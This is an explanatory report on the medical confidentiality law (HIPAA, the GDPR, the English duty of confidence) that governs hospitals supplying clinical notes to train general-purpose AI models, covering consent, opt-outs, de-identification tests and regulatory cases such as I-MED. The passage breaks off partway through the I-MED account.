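# Medical Confidentiality Law and the Training of General-Purpose AI Models on Clinical Records

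## How does training a model use patient records, and which laws guard them?

Medical confidentiality law governs when a doctor, hospital or insurer may use information about a patient and with whom they may share it. Most of this law is older than large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers need vast amounts of text to train these models, and hospitals hold a great deal that developers cannot collect from the web. This raises the question of whether a hospital may supply its patients' records to train a general-purpose model, which is trained on broad data to do many tasks for many users rather than built for one clinical job. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all give health information special protection, but they differ on who must comply and on what puts a record outside the law.

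### What a clinical record contains

A clinical record is the information a care provider keeps about a patient. Some of it is coded, meaning that staff enter diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in fixed fields, often with a standard vocabulary such as ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The rest is free text, including consultation notes, discharge letters, imaging reports and nursing notes. Clinicians record their reasoning in the free text. A table of readings can show that a patient's blood pressure fell, while the note, in an example from *Multimodal data for predictive medicine*, gives septic shock as the likely cause.

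Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, measured how much free-text notes add to coded data. They used software to pick out medical concepts from the notes of 1.8 million Dutch general-practice patients, then looked for a code of similar meaning in the same patient's record. Only 13% of the concepts in the notes had a matching code, while 42% of the coded concepts appeared in the notes. The team's threshold for similarity was at the strict end of the plausible range, which lowers both figures, and counting concepts doesn't measure how much each one matters. Still, studies of narrower subjects also found information in the notes that was missing from the codes. In French hospital records, *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025) found that software searching the notes identified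 social circumstances, such as housing, for 95.8% of the patients with relevant information, compared with 2.8% for diagnostic codes. In the stroke registry used in *Decoding Complications*, staff had recorded 54.3% of complications, excluding deaths, only in free text.

Free text also reveals more about patients than any other part of the record. Letters and reports routinely carry names and addresses, and notes can cover a patient's family circumstances or sex life, as Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. Software finds most names, but one-off details are much harder to catch, such as a flat on the fourteenth floor of a council block with a broken lift, or a release from prison on a particular date. Such details occur more often in text than in codes. Somebody who already knows one about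 a neighbour could use it to pick out the neighbour's record and read the rest. Ford and colleagues nonetheless rate the risk of re-identification as very low for de-identified text inside a secure environment, a controlled computing system where approved users analyse records and only checked results may leave. A hospital that sends its notes to a developer may well no longer meet that condition.

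### From hospital database to model weights

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, trained a family of language models on its own clinical notes. Staff used database queries to extract the notes from the record system and copy them as plain files to a computing cluster on the hospital's premises. They then joined the narrative fields, cleaned up the punctuation and removed notes of fewer than ten words. This left 180 million notes on 11.7 million patients, written between 2003 and 2023 and totaling about 60 billion words.

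NYU then used the text "as-is", and the notes never left its own systems. A hospital that supplies notes to outsiders would ordinarily first run software that searches for names, dates, addresses and other identifiers and replaces each with a tag or an invented substitute, so that "Mrs Alvarez" becomes "[patient name]" or "Mrs Brown". Clinical foundation models are large models trained mainly on patient records and then adapted to many medical tasks. According to Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, developers have trained most of these models on data processed to make patients less identifiable.

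The next step is pretraining, in which the developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. The trained model can memorise particular passages and reproduce them, although its weights are not a database of notes.

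NYU pretrained its models from scratch on a mix of its notes and web text. A developer can also train an existing model further on the notes, which is called continued pretraining. This costs less, but Jiang and colleagues found that the gains level off sooner. For a general-purpose model, the notes would be one of many sources of training data, whether they were added at the start or later.

Fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model a particular task from labelled examples, often using patient records again. NYU gave its models discharge notes with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days, and trained them to give the answer in the record. Some hospitals fine-tune on notes that still contain names, so a model pretrained on de-identified data is then trained on records from a new set of identifiable patients.

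The last step is release. A hospital may keep the model inside its own systems. A developer may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and offer the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send text and receive a reply. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat this choice as a large part of the privacy risk. An API operator can log queries, slow down customers who seem to be trying to extract training data, and restrict access if a leak is discovered. Once the weights are public, anyone can probe or retrain the model as often as they like.

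### What the notes are worth to a developer

Jiang and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for why a developer would train on patient records. They compared their models with general ones on five predictions that hospitals care about: readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness, and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. They scored each model by AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the chance that the model scores a patient who had the outcome higher than one who did not, so 50% is no better than guessing.

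| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on NYU's tasks? | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B (NYU notes and web text) | 1 billion | Yes | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Yes | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | No | 59.5% |

A small model trained on hospital notes beat a model seventy times its size, even after both were fine-tuned on the same tasks. Without fine-tuning, a general model came close only in predicting death in hospital, where DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2%. The researchers suspect that published case reports describe the signs of approaching death well enough for a model to learn them from the web. Little is published about why a New York insurer denied a claim, so a model has less opportunity to learn to predict denials that way.

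The result should be discounted somewhat, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are well behind the general models of late 2026 and much of Lang1's advantage came from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Lang1 did no better than chance on these tasks. With all the labelled data available, pretraining added only 4.7 points over starting from random weights. Pretraining on notes helped most when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled examples, Lang1 scored 17.9 points higher than a model of similar size that had trained further on biomedical text, which suggests that journal articles are a poor substitute for notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) had already found that small models trained on clinical text could match or beat much larger general ones.

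None of this shows that adding clinical notes to a general-purpose model improves it for its many other users. Jiang and colleagues conclude that hospitals should instead train their own small models and keep the data in-house. The computing for Lang1 cost about $180,000. Developers of general-purpose models are interested in notes because they reasonably infer that notes contain information about illness and hospitals that the web does not.

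### HIPAA, the GDPR and the duty of confidence

The main US federal protection for patient records is the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first issued in 2000 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), it binds health insurers, healthcare providers that conduct standard transactions, such as billing, electronically, and the clearinghouses that convert data between them. It also binds their business associates, the contractors that handle patient information on their behalf. These bodies may not use or disclose protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information that they hold, unless the Rule permits it or the patient authorises it in writing. HHS states that there are "no restrictions on the use or disclosure" of de-identified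 data, which is data that meets one of the Rule's two tests for no longer identifying anyone. When a hospital makes a permitted disclosure to an organisation that HIPAA does not regulate, the Rule does not apply to that organisation's copy of the information. But a developer that receives the notes as the hospital's business associate remains bound by the Rule, and the hospital cannot waive the Rule's limits by contract. The Congressional Research Service lists how these rules apply to research that trains AI on health data as an open issue for Congress.

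The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which the official text on EUR-Lex defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It applies to every organisation established in the Union, wherever it processes the data, and to some outside it. It does not protect the data of dead people, which matters for archives that go back decades. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, including health data, unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent, the provision of care, or scientific research with a basis in law. The organisation also needs a lawful basis under Article 6. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, generally remains personal data. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, from which nobody can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. A developer that receives identifiable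 notes and decides what to do with them becomes a controller, the party responsible for the processing, and takes on duties of its own. The United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the EU and has been amending it since. The UK version, still entitled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), retains the ban on processing health data, and the ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* lists ten exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, the research exception has also required compliance with a separate Article 84B.

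English law also imposes a duty of confidence, which comes from court decisions rather than a single statute. A doctor must not use or disclose what a patient confided without a legal ground. *Confidentiality*, guidance from the GMC, which regulates UK doctors, gives three: the patient's consent, a legal requirement or court order, and the public interest. NHS England's *Consent and confidential patient information* treats consent to sharing for the patient's own care as implied, since patients expect the people treating them to know their history. For other uses, staff normally need explicit consent or an official approval (section 251 support) that lifts the duty for medical research or health service planning when asking patients is impracticable. A hospital must satisfy both this duty and the UK GDPR. Complying with the GDPR does not excuse a breach of confidence, and according to the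 GMC, a disclosure that breaches confidence is also unlawful under data protection law.

### Primary and secondary use

Implied consent covers primary use of a record, which is use in caring for the patient it describes. It does not cover secondary use, which is everything else, from counting infections to setting budgets. Much of the law depends on this distinction. Pretraining a model on clinical notes is secondary use whoever does it, including NYU, because no patient's own treatment depends on it.

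Laws differ slightly on where primary use ends and secondary use begins. The European Health Data Space Regulation, an EU law of 2025 still in its transition period, counts related administrative and reimbursement services as primary use. It limits secondary use to the purposes listed in its Chapter IV (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*, 2025). *Possibilities for secondary data use of electronic health records with WiseSpace de-identification* takes a broader definition of secondary use from earlier work, which includes marketing and other commercial activities. HIPAA does not divide uses into primary and secondary. It lets hospitals use PHI without authorisation for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include a good deal of quality review and business management that a patient might not think of as care.

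### A hospital group and a developer

Suppose a hospital group holds 10 million notes on one million patients. A developer asks for all the notes to pretrain a general-purpose model, which it will sell to any customer through an API. The developer provides no medical care and has no relationship with the patients, who gave their histories to doctors and nurses to get well.

If the group's notes are as long as NYU's on average, the archive would contain about three to six billion words. That is a large body of medical writing, but it would make up less than a tenth of one percent of the 9 trillion tokens used to train even a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Individual patients can still be harmed, however small the notes' share of the training data.

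Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a closely related case. Patients agree to the use of their records for medical research, and years later the hospital contributes those records to a pretraining dataset for a model with broad commercial uses. Some patients then withdraw their consent, but their data has already shaped the model's weights and nobody can easily remove it.

The hospital group's lawyers would have to work through the following:

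- Does the group need each patient's consent, or can an exception or an official approval take its place?
- If the group strips out names and other identifiers, are the notes still about identifiable people in law, and does the answer change once the developer holds them?
- What is the training for? The law may treat it as research, as part of running a hospital, or as the plain sale of data, and different rules follow.
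- What becomes of the model? If passages from the notes survive in the weights, the developer may be holding patient data, and offering it through the API, long after it has deleted the files.

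## Can patients consent to having their records used for training?

A patient can agree to almost any use of their own record, but US, EU and English law all require the patient to have a fair idea of what they are agreeing to. It is hard to give patients that understanding for a general-purpose model, because when they sign, even the developer doesn't know how customers will use the model. US law accommodates this uncertainty more easily than EU or English law.

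### HIPAA authorisation

Under HIPAA, a patient gives permission by signing an authorisation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020) lists what the form must contain:

- a description of the information in a "specific and meaningful fashion"
- the people or organisations that may disclose it and those that may receive it, by name or by class
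- each purpose of the use or disclosure
- an expiry date or event, though for research the form may simply give "none"
- the date and the signature of the patient or a personal representative

The authorisation form must also explain how to revoke it, and warn that the recipient may pass the information on without HIPAA's protection. If the hospital is selling the information, the form must disclose the payment. The hospital cannot refuse ordinary treatment to a patient who won't sign. Psychotherapy notes need a separate authorisation, so one form would not cover a whole archive.

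Describing the purpose is the hard part of writing a consent form. HHS's *Guidance on HIPAA and Individual Authorization of Uses and Disclosures* (2018) says that a form for future research need not name each study, but must describe the purposes well enough for the patient to reasonably expect such research. HHS called this guidance interim while it took further advice on how much description is enough.

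Suppose a form tells patients that the hospital will sell their notes to a named company to train an AI model, which the company will sell to anyone for any lawful use. This form would probably be valid, though many patients would refuse to sign it. One could object that "any lawful use" describes no purpose, and that HHS relaxed its reading for research, where there is at least a field of study to name. But HIPAA requires the form to state the purpose of the disclosure, which here is training. Customers' later uses of the model are not disclosures by the hospital. If the training did not count as research, the form would also need a real expiry date or event.

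### Explicit and broad consent under the GDPR

Article 9(2)(a) of the GDPR lifts the ban on processing health data if the patient gives explicit consent for specified purposes. The patient has to state their agreement, for example by signing, and a hospital cannot infer it from silence. The consent must also be informed and freely given. The EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) that being a patient does not in itself prevent a free choice, unless illness severely affects the person's capacity. But a hospital that wants records for research unconnected with a patient's care has to ask for that separately. The consultation on the draft ended on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*.

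Under Recital 33, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, researchers who do not yet know exactly what they will study may ask for "broad consent" to an area of research. The EDPB accepts this for health data too. The area must be more specific than "scientific research"; oncology, for example, would qualify. In an example from the EDPB, a network of university hospitals asks patients to agree to research in a list of medical disciplines. An ethics committee reviews each project, a website announces it, and patients can withdraw. After five years, the hospitals stop adding new data about a patient unless the patient agrees again. The EDPB also describes "dynamic consent", in which researchers ask patients again as each new project takes shape.

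The developer of a general-purpose model cannot name an area of research for patients to consent to, because the same model drafts legal letters as readily as discharge summaries. The EDPB accepts a loosely defined purpose at the start because patients learn more later and can withdraw if they dislike a project. But the developer trains a general-purpose model once, and customers then keep finding new uses for it without anyone going back to the patients.

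The developer has a better chance if it instead asks for ordinary explicit consent to one act, the training of a particular commercial model. The EDPB wants the stated purpose to be clear enough for patients to understand it and for the controller to work out which data it needs. Patients can understand that a company will use their notes to train a chatbot that it will sell. The developer would find it much harder to show which notes the chatbot needs, since almost any text might help a little. A regulator could reasonably accept or reject this kind of consent.

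Patients also cannot consent on behalf of other people mentioned in their records. A psychiatric note may record a mother's drinking or a brother's HIV, and the GDPR protects those relatives' information too.

### Consent under the duty of confidence

English law does not require consent to disclosure of confidential information to take a particular form. Doctors may infer consent for the patient's own care, and the General Medical Council also allows them to infer it for some closely related uses, such as an audit by the team that gave the care. They cannot infer consent to a use that would surprise the patient. In the Royal Free case, the National Data Guardian, England's adviser on patient information, rejected implied consent even for testing a clinical app. A patient who tells a nurse about a miscarriage does not expect a software company to train a product on the conversation, so the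 hospital would need express consent or some other authority for that use.

### Old consents to "medical research"

Many patients have already signed a research consent, and a hospital might hope to rely on it for AI training. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which research records are reused for a commercial model, and they call this reuse "purpose drift". They hold the hospital responsible for showing that the new use is lawful and compatible with the old one.

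Under HIPAA, the hospital's use of the records has to match the authorisation. A form that names university researchers as the recipients does not permit disclosure to a software company, and the hospital cannot sell records under a form that does not mention payment. Even if the form covers both points, a patient who agreed to "medical research" in 2012 is unlikely to have expected their notes to be used to train a chatbot.

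Research ethics rules often require consent to take part in a study, but the EDPB warns that this is not always valid consent to process personal data under EU law. Even where the consent was valid, the board expects researchers to ask again if a new project falls outside the agreed area or would surprise the participants. The duty of confidence requires much the same, because it depends on what the hospital told the patient.

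A consent form that mentioned commercial partners and computer analysis might well cover training a clinical foundation model that predicts disease. It would be a poor basis for training a model used mainly outside medicine.

### Withdrawing after training

A patient may revoke a HIPAA authorisation in writing at any time, except to the extent that the hospital has already acted on it. Revocation stops further disclosures, but gives the patient no claim on a copy that an unregulated developer already holds. The patient also has to notify the hospital that discloses the records. In an HHS example, a patient writes only to an outside researcher, who has no duty to tell the hospitals, and they may keep sending records in good faith.

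The GDPR gives more protection to a patient who withdraws consent. Training that took place before the withdrawal remains lawful, but the developer must stop processing the data and must delete or anonymise it unless there is another legal basis for keeping it. An exception allows researchers to refuse erasure that would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB reads this exception narrowly and observes that a project with many participants may be able to lose some without such harm. A developer with notes on a million patients would struggle to argue that erasing one patient's notes would seriously impair its research.

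If a patient withdraws consent, the developer can easily delete the files, and can also leave the patient out of its next model. But training on the notes has already changed the existing model's weights, and training it again without them means paying for the training twice. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest, where feasible, targeted retraining or "machine unlearning", which aims to remove a record's influence without starting again. Filters on the model's output can block known leaks, but the memorised text stays in the weights. Whether a patient can demand more depends on whether the weights themselves count as personal data.

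The right to withdraw is therefore most useful before training starts. A developer could wait a few months after collecting consent before starting to train, and tell patients when training will begin. *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* recommends that consent forms explain the "practical irreversibility" of training and how little anyone knows about what future models will be able to infer.

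### What patients say they would accept

Surveys find that people are more willing to share records with universities than with companies. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* covers 1,279 people questioned in May 2026. Two German surveys, *Health data sharing in Germany* and *Sharing health data for research purposes*, make a similar comparison. The second was conducted by telephone in 2022.

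| Survey | Question | Academic or public research | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding Patient Data | Support for the NHS working with them | About 50% | Drug companies 42%, technology companies 35% |
| *Health data sharing in Germany* | Willingness to share health data | 43% | Private research institutions 29% |
| *Sharing health data for research purposes* | Willingness to share anonymised data | German universities 91% | Drug companies 30% |

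The German surveys differ widely on willingness to share data with academic researchers, perhaps because the 2022 question specified anonymised data. In both surveys, respondents are less willing to share with commercial users than with academic ones. They are especially reluctant to share with technology companies, with 66% of respondents in *Health data sharing in Germany* unwilling to do so. A review, *The Genetic Data Market*, likewise reports that patients are most willing to share with their own hospital and much less willing when outside commercial interests are involved.

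King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) asked directly about training. The polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 adults in March 2026 and split them into two groups. In the group asked about NHS records that could identify them, 33% were comfortable with the records being used to train AI and 47% were uncomfortable. In the group asked about records that would not identify them, 40% were comfortable and 36% were uncomfortable. Both questions described AI tools that "could benefit future patients", so the results probably overstate support for training a general-purpose model that a company sells.

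Participants in the eight UK focus groups in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* would accept commercial involvement if someone clearly showed them the benefit to patients. They preferred sharing data for a defined purpose to building large general collections. Understanding Patient Data has also found more support for specific examples of data use than for data use in the abstract. A developer of a general-purpose model has few specific examples to offer, and the ones it picks for a consent form may have little to do with how most customers use the product.

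Another risk is that patients will sign because they trust the hospital that is asking. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports a Health Foundation poll in which 66% of respondents trusted local NHS hospitals and clinics with their health data, while 40% trusted the companies that supply the NHS with software.

### The cost of asking, and who says yes

At five minutes of staff time per patient, asking a million patients would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for fifty people. Sending the request through an app takes much less staff time but misses many people. In the Understanding Patient Data survey, 74% of respondents had the NHS App or its equivalent and 48% used it regularly. Some patients have moved without leaving an address, and many in an archive that goes back twenty years have died. HIPAA lets a personal representative sign for a dead patient, if the hospital can find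 one. The GDPR does not protect the dead, but the English duty of confidence continues after death.

Patients who agree may also differ from those who don't, which researchers call consent bias. In the King's College London survey, among people asked about records that would not identify them, 49% of men and 32% of women were comfortable with AI training. If a hospital asked equal numbers of men and women and only the comfortable ones signed, about 60% of the patients in its training data would be men, or 63% if the records were identifiable. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because feeling comfortable in a survey is not the same as signing a consent form.

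*LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* argues that critics of opt-in consent often overstate selection bias, and that standard statistical methods can deal with it. This is partly right. If fewer women consent, a developer can give their notes more weight, since the hospital knows each patient's sex. But it cannot correct for a reason to refuse that isn't in the record, such as fear of an abusive partner. Selection bias matters less for a language model than for a study of how common a disease is, because the developer wants varied text more than an exact cross-section of patients, and even a third of a large archive is a lot of text. The bias would do the most harm if some groups, such as patients with addictions, refused almost entirely.

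### Opt-outs and public deliberation

With an opt-out, a hospital announces its plans and includes everyone who does not object. This mostly solves the problem of scale. *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues, 2025) reports a consultation with patients, carers and the public about AI and opt-out consent for a project that would predict strokes from the records of 118,736 people.

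An opt-out is a fair substitute for consent only if people know about it, and many do not. In the Understanding Patient Data survey, 36% did not know they could opt out of sharing and another 21% were unsure. The survey also found that 27% thought they had opted out, while the national register showed that 5.62% had. The comparison is rough because the survey covers the whole UK and the register only England, but it suggests that about one adult in five wrongly believes their records are excluded from sharing. *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* cites research in which 88% preferred opting in and 12% opting out.

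A patient's silence under an opt-out scheme is not legal consent. HIPAA requires a signature and the GDPR requires an explicit statement, and patients who do nothing give neither. An opt-out scheme therefore needs another legal ground, as in England's national scheme and the European Health Data Space.

In public deliberation, a group of patients hears evidence and sets conditions on behalf of the rest. The EDPB suggests that an oversight body reviewing research under broad consent might include a participants' representative. In Canada, the FPT Privacy Regulators' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026) urges governments to involve patient and family committees in writing the rules. A panel has time to ask who profits and who will see the model's output, which few people do when handed a form. But it cannot waive the rights of patients who did not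 take part. *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* (Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous, 2026) calls for patient-led governance in addition to a separate opt-in for training, and rightly does not offer it as a replacement. A panel that shared the UK focus groups' views might also refuse a general-purpose model outright, because such a model has no defined purpose.

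### The hospital group asks its patients

The hospital group with 10 million notes should write a new consent form instead of relying on its old research consents. In the United States, the form would name the developer, describe the notes, disclose any payment and state that the developer will sell the trained model. The group would exclude psychotherapy notes. In the EU, the group would keep the request separate from its admission papers, state that nobody can list the model's future uses, and give the date after which withdrawal can no longer change the model. An English group could use a similar form to obtain consent under both the duty of confidence and the UK GDPR.

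If a million patients were asked to sign a consent form and 33% did, matching the share in the King's College London survey who were comfortable with AI training on identifiable records, about 330,000 patients would be included. At ten notes each, that would be 3.3 million notes, or at least a billion words, which a developer might well want. But 33% is optimistic, because the survey question promised a benefit to patients and respondents did not have to return a form.

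The other 670,000 patients would not have consented, because they refused, never saw the request or had died. To use any of their notes that the law still protects, the group would need another legal ground or a way to anonymize the notes.

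## When do de-identified records fall outside the law?

A hospital that lacks a patient's consent can try to remove whatever identifies the patient, so that the law no longer protects the notes. In the US, HIPAA lets the hospital do this by deleting a fixed list of details or by having an expert determine that the remaining risk of identification is very small. The EU's GDPR has no such list, and it can still cover a file that HIPAA no longer protects.

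### Safe Harbor

The simpler of HIPAA's two tests, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier. They have to go whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives the list:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people share them
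- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

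The last item covers any other unique identifier. Examples in HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) include a clinical trial record number, a barcode unique to one patient, and the occupation "current President of State University". Parts of identifiers count too, so a file with patients' initials does not qualify under this method.

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient, which HHS takes to mean clear and direct knowledge. If a patient gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once, and the hospital knows that newspapers covered the birth, her record fails the test even with all the listed identifiers removed. A file also fails if the developer receiving it has told the hospital that it can identify the patients. Reading studies about re-identification does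 not by itself give a hospital actual knowledge, because HHS does not expect it to assume that every recipient has the researchers' skills.

The same rules apply to free text and coded fields. The hospital must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, if it is recognisable as one. HHS accepts that a doctor's account of a patient's history or lifestyle may make the patient easy to identify, but whether the hospital must remove more than the listed identifiers depends on what it actually knows. In one example, the words "Newark, NJ" appear without context in a new patient's intake notes. The hospital may leave them in because nobody can tell whether the patient lives in Newark or had a car crash there.

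Safe Harbor's knowledge condition oddly becomes easier to meet as an archive grows. Nobody at the hospital will read all of 10 million notes, so the hospital will know little about what they reveal. But removing every listed identifier becomes harder, and Safe Harbor allows no errors. If software left a name in one note in a thousand, 10,000 notes would still contain one. For free text in bulk, a hospital is legally safer using HIPAA's other test, expert determination.

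### Expert Determination

Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable knowledge and experience of accepted statistical methods assesses the file. The expert must find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could use the file, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify a patient, and must document the methods and results. HHS does not require a particular degree or certificate, though its enforcement office would review the expert's training and experience in an investigation. The hospital must show HHS the documentation on request but does not need approval beforehand.

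HHS gives no figure for a "very small" risk, but it describes three conditions for linking a record to a name: the record must be distinctive, a source with names, such as a voter register, must exist, and there must be a way to match the two. According to estimates that HHS cites, year of birth, sex and the first three ZIP digits single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. When HHS wrote the guidance, the voter register was free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might consider the same data riskier in North Carolina.

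If the risk is too high, the expert can delete a risky field, remove an unusual patient's records or replace exact ages with five-year bands, and then assess the file again. Some experts put an end date on their findings because technology and public data change, although the Privacy Rule does not require one.

A general-purpose model makes it harder to say who the anticipated recipients are. The developer's engineers clearly are, but if the model can repeat passages from the notes, its customers may receive patient information too, and anybody can become a customer. The 2012 guidance does not cover this. A careful expert would assess both groups, and would also consider that the developer probably already holds a copy of much of the public web, where obituaries, local news and family blogs attach names to the kind of detail that notes contain.

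HHS acknowledges that both tests leave some risk of identification, but once a file passes either one, the hospital may share or sell it without a contract restricting its use. The Rule's ban on disclosing a whole medical record without specific justification no longer applies. The hospital may keep a code that lets it trace each note back to the patient, as long as it does not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it. A business associate may de-identify the notes only if its agreement with the hospital allows it.

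### The limited data set

HIPAA also has a middle tier, the limited data set. The hospital must remove 16 direct identifiers, including names, street addresses and record numbers, but may keep exact dates, towns and full ZIP codes. It does not have to remove every other unique characteristic that could identify a patient. Dates are useful for training because they show how quickly an illness progressed and how long a treatment took to work.

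A limited data set remains protected health information. The eCFR text allows a hospital to disclose it only for research, public health or health care operations, and only under a data use agreement. The agreement must set out who may use or receive the data. The recipient must safeguard the data, report any misuse it learns of, and promise not to identify or contact the patients.

The developer of a general-purpose model could use this tier only if its training fell within one of the three purposes. Even then, the developer would have trouble keeping its promises if the model repeated passages from the records to customers the agreement did not cover.

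### Identifiability under the GDPR

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out. Relevant factors include cost, time and available technology. Deleting a fixed list of details does not guarantee that a file is anonymous, and an expert's report is evidence of anonymity but not conclusive proof.

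The European Commission summarised the case law in a proposed recital, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) reproduces. Under the recital, a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. As an example of such a prohibition, the Commission cites the European Health Data Space Regulation, which bars health data users from re-identifying people. A hospital can put a similar ban in its contract with a developer, but a contractual ban is weaker evidence than a statutory one that re-identification is unlikely, particularly if the developer could break it easily and unnoticed.

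Lawyers long disagreed about whether coded data counted as personal data for everyone as long as somebody held the key. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments in coded form to Deloitte, its valuer, without having told the people who wrote them that it would. Some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

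In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". If coding prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal in that recipient's hands. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had a duty to inform people when it collected their comments, and it could identify them then. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

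The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does. The UK GDPR has the same basic test, although UK courts need not follow EU rulings made since Brexit.

The ruling therefore helps the developer more than the hospital. If a developer has no realistic way to identify patients, it may be able to treat coded notes as anonymous. The hospital still holds the original records, so it handles personal data when it prepares and sends the notes. The GDPR's conditions for processing health data still apply to that work, and the hospital must tell patients who will receive the notes. US law is more lenient here because HIPAA expressly permits a hospital to use PHI to create de-identified data.

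The Court also held that personal opinions are closely linked to the person who expresses them. Clinical notes are full of doctors' opinions, so a note that no longer identifies the patient may still be personal data about the doctor who wrote it, if someone can identify that doctor.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding a version of this relative approach to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could. It also would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

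The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* (2026) calls the issue a "red line" for them. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Later that month, the Council presidency circulated a draft without the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026).

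The Council, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position would keep the current definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation. An earlier Council paper suggested doing this through a new Article 29a, which would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and have the EDPB issue an opinion on pseudonymisation.

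The European Parliament had not agreed its own position when the Council announced its mandate, and final negotiations cannot start until it does. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed over 1,000 amendments that members had tabled on the GDPR and online privacy. For now, the existing definition applies, as interpreted in *EDPS v SRB*. Even the Commission's version would have changed little for a hospital that keeps its original records, because the hospital can still identify its patients under any of these definitions.

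### What regulators have accepted and rejected

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, has examined a transfer much like the one the hospital group is considering. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED, the country's largest medical imaging network, supplied Annalise.ai with fewer than 30 million patient studies (complete imaging sessions) and a similar number of written reports. Annalise.ai, then a joint venture between I-MED and the AI company Harrison.ai, used the data to train a diagnostic model. I-MED neither told the patients nor asked for their consent.

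According to OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, I-MED first separated the data from its main systems and scanned the records with text recognition software. It hashed patient numbers, names, addresses and phone numbers, using a mathematical function to turn each into a string of characters. It also shifted dates at random, grouped unusual values into large categories, and blacked out text within an image or near its edge. Its contract required secure storage and barred Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable or passing the data on.

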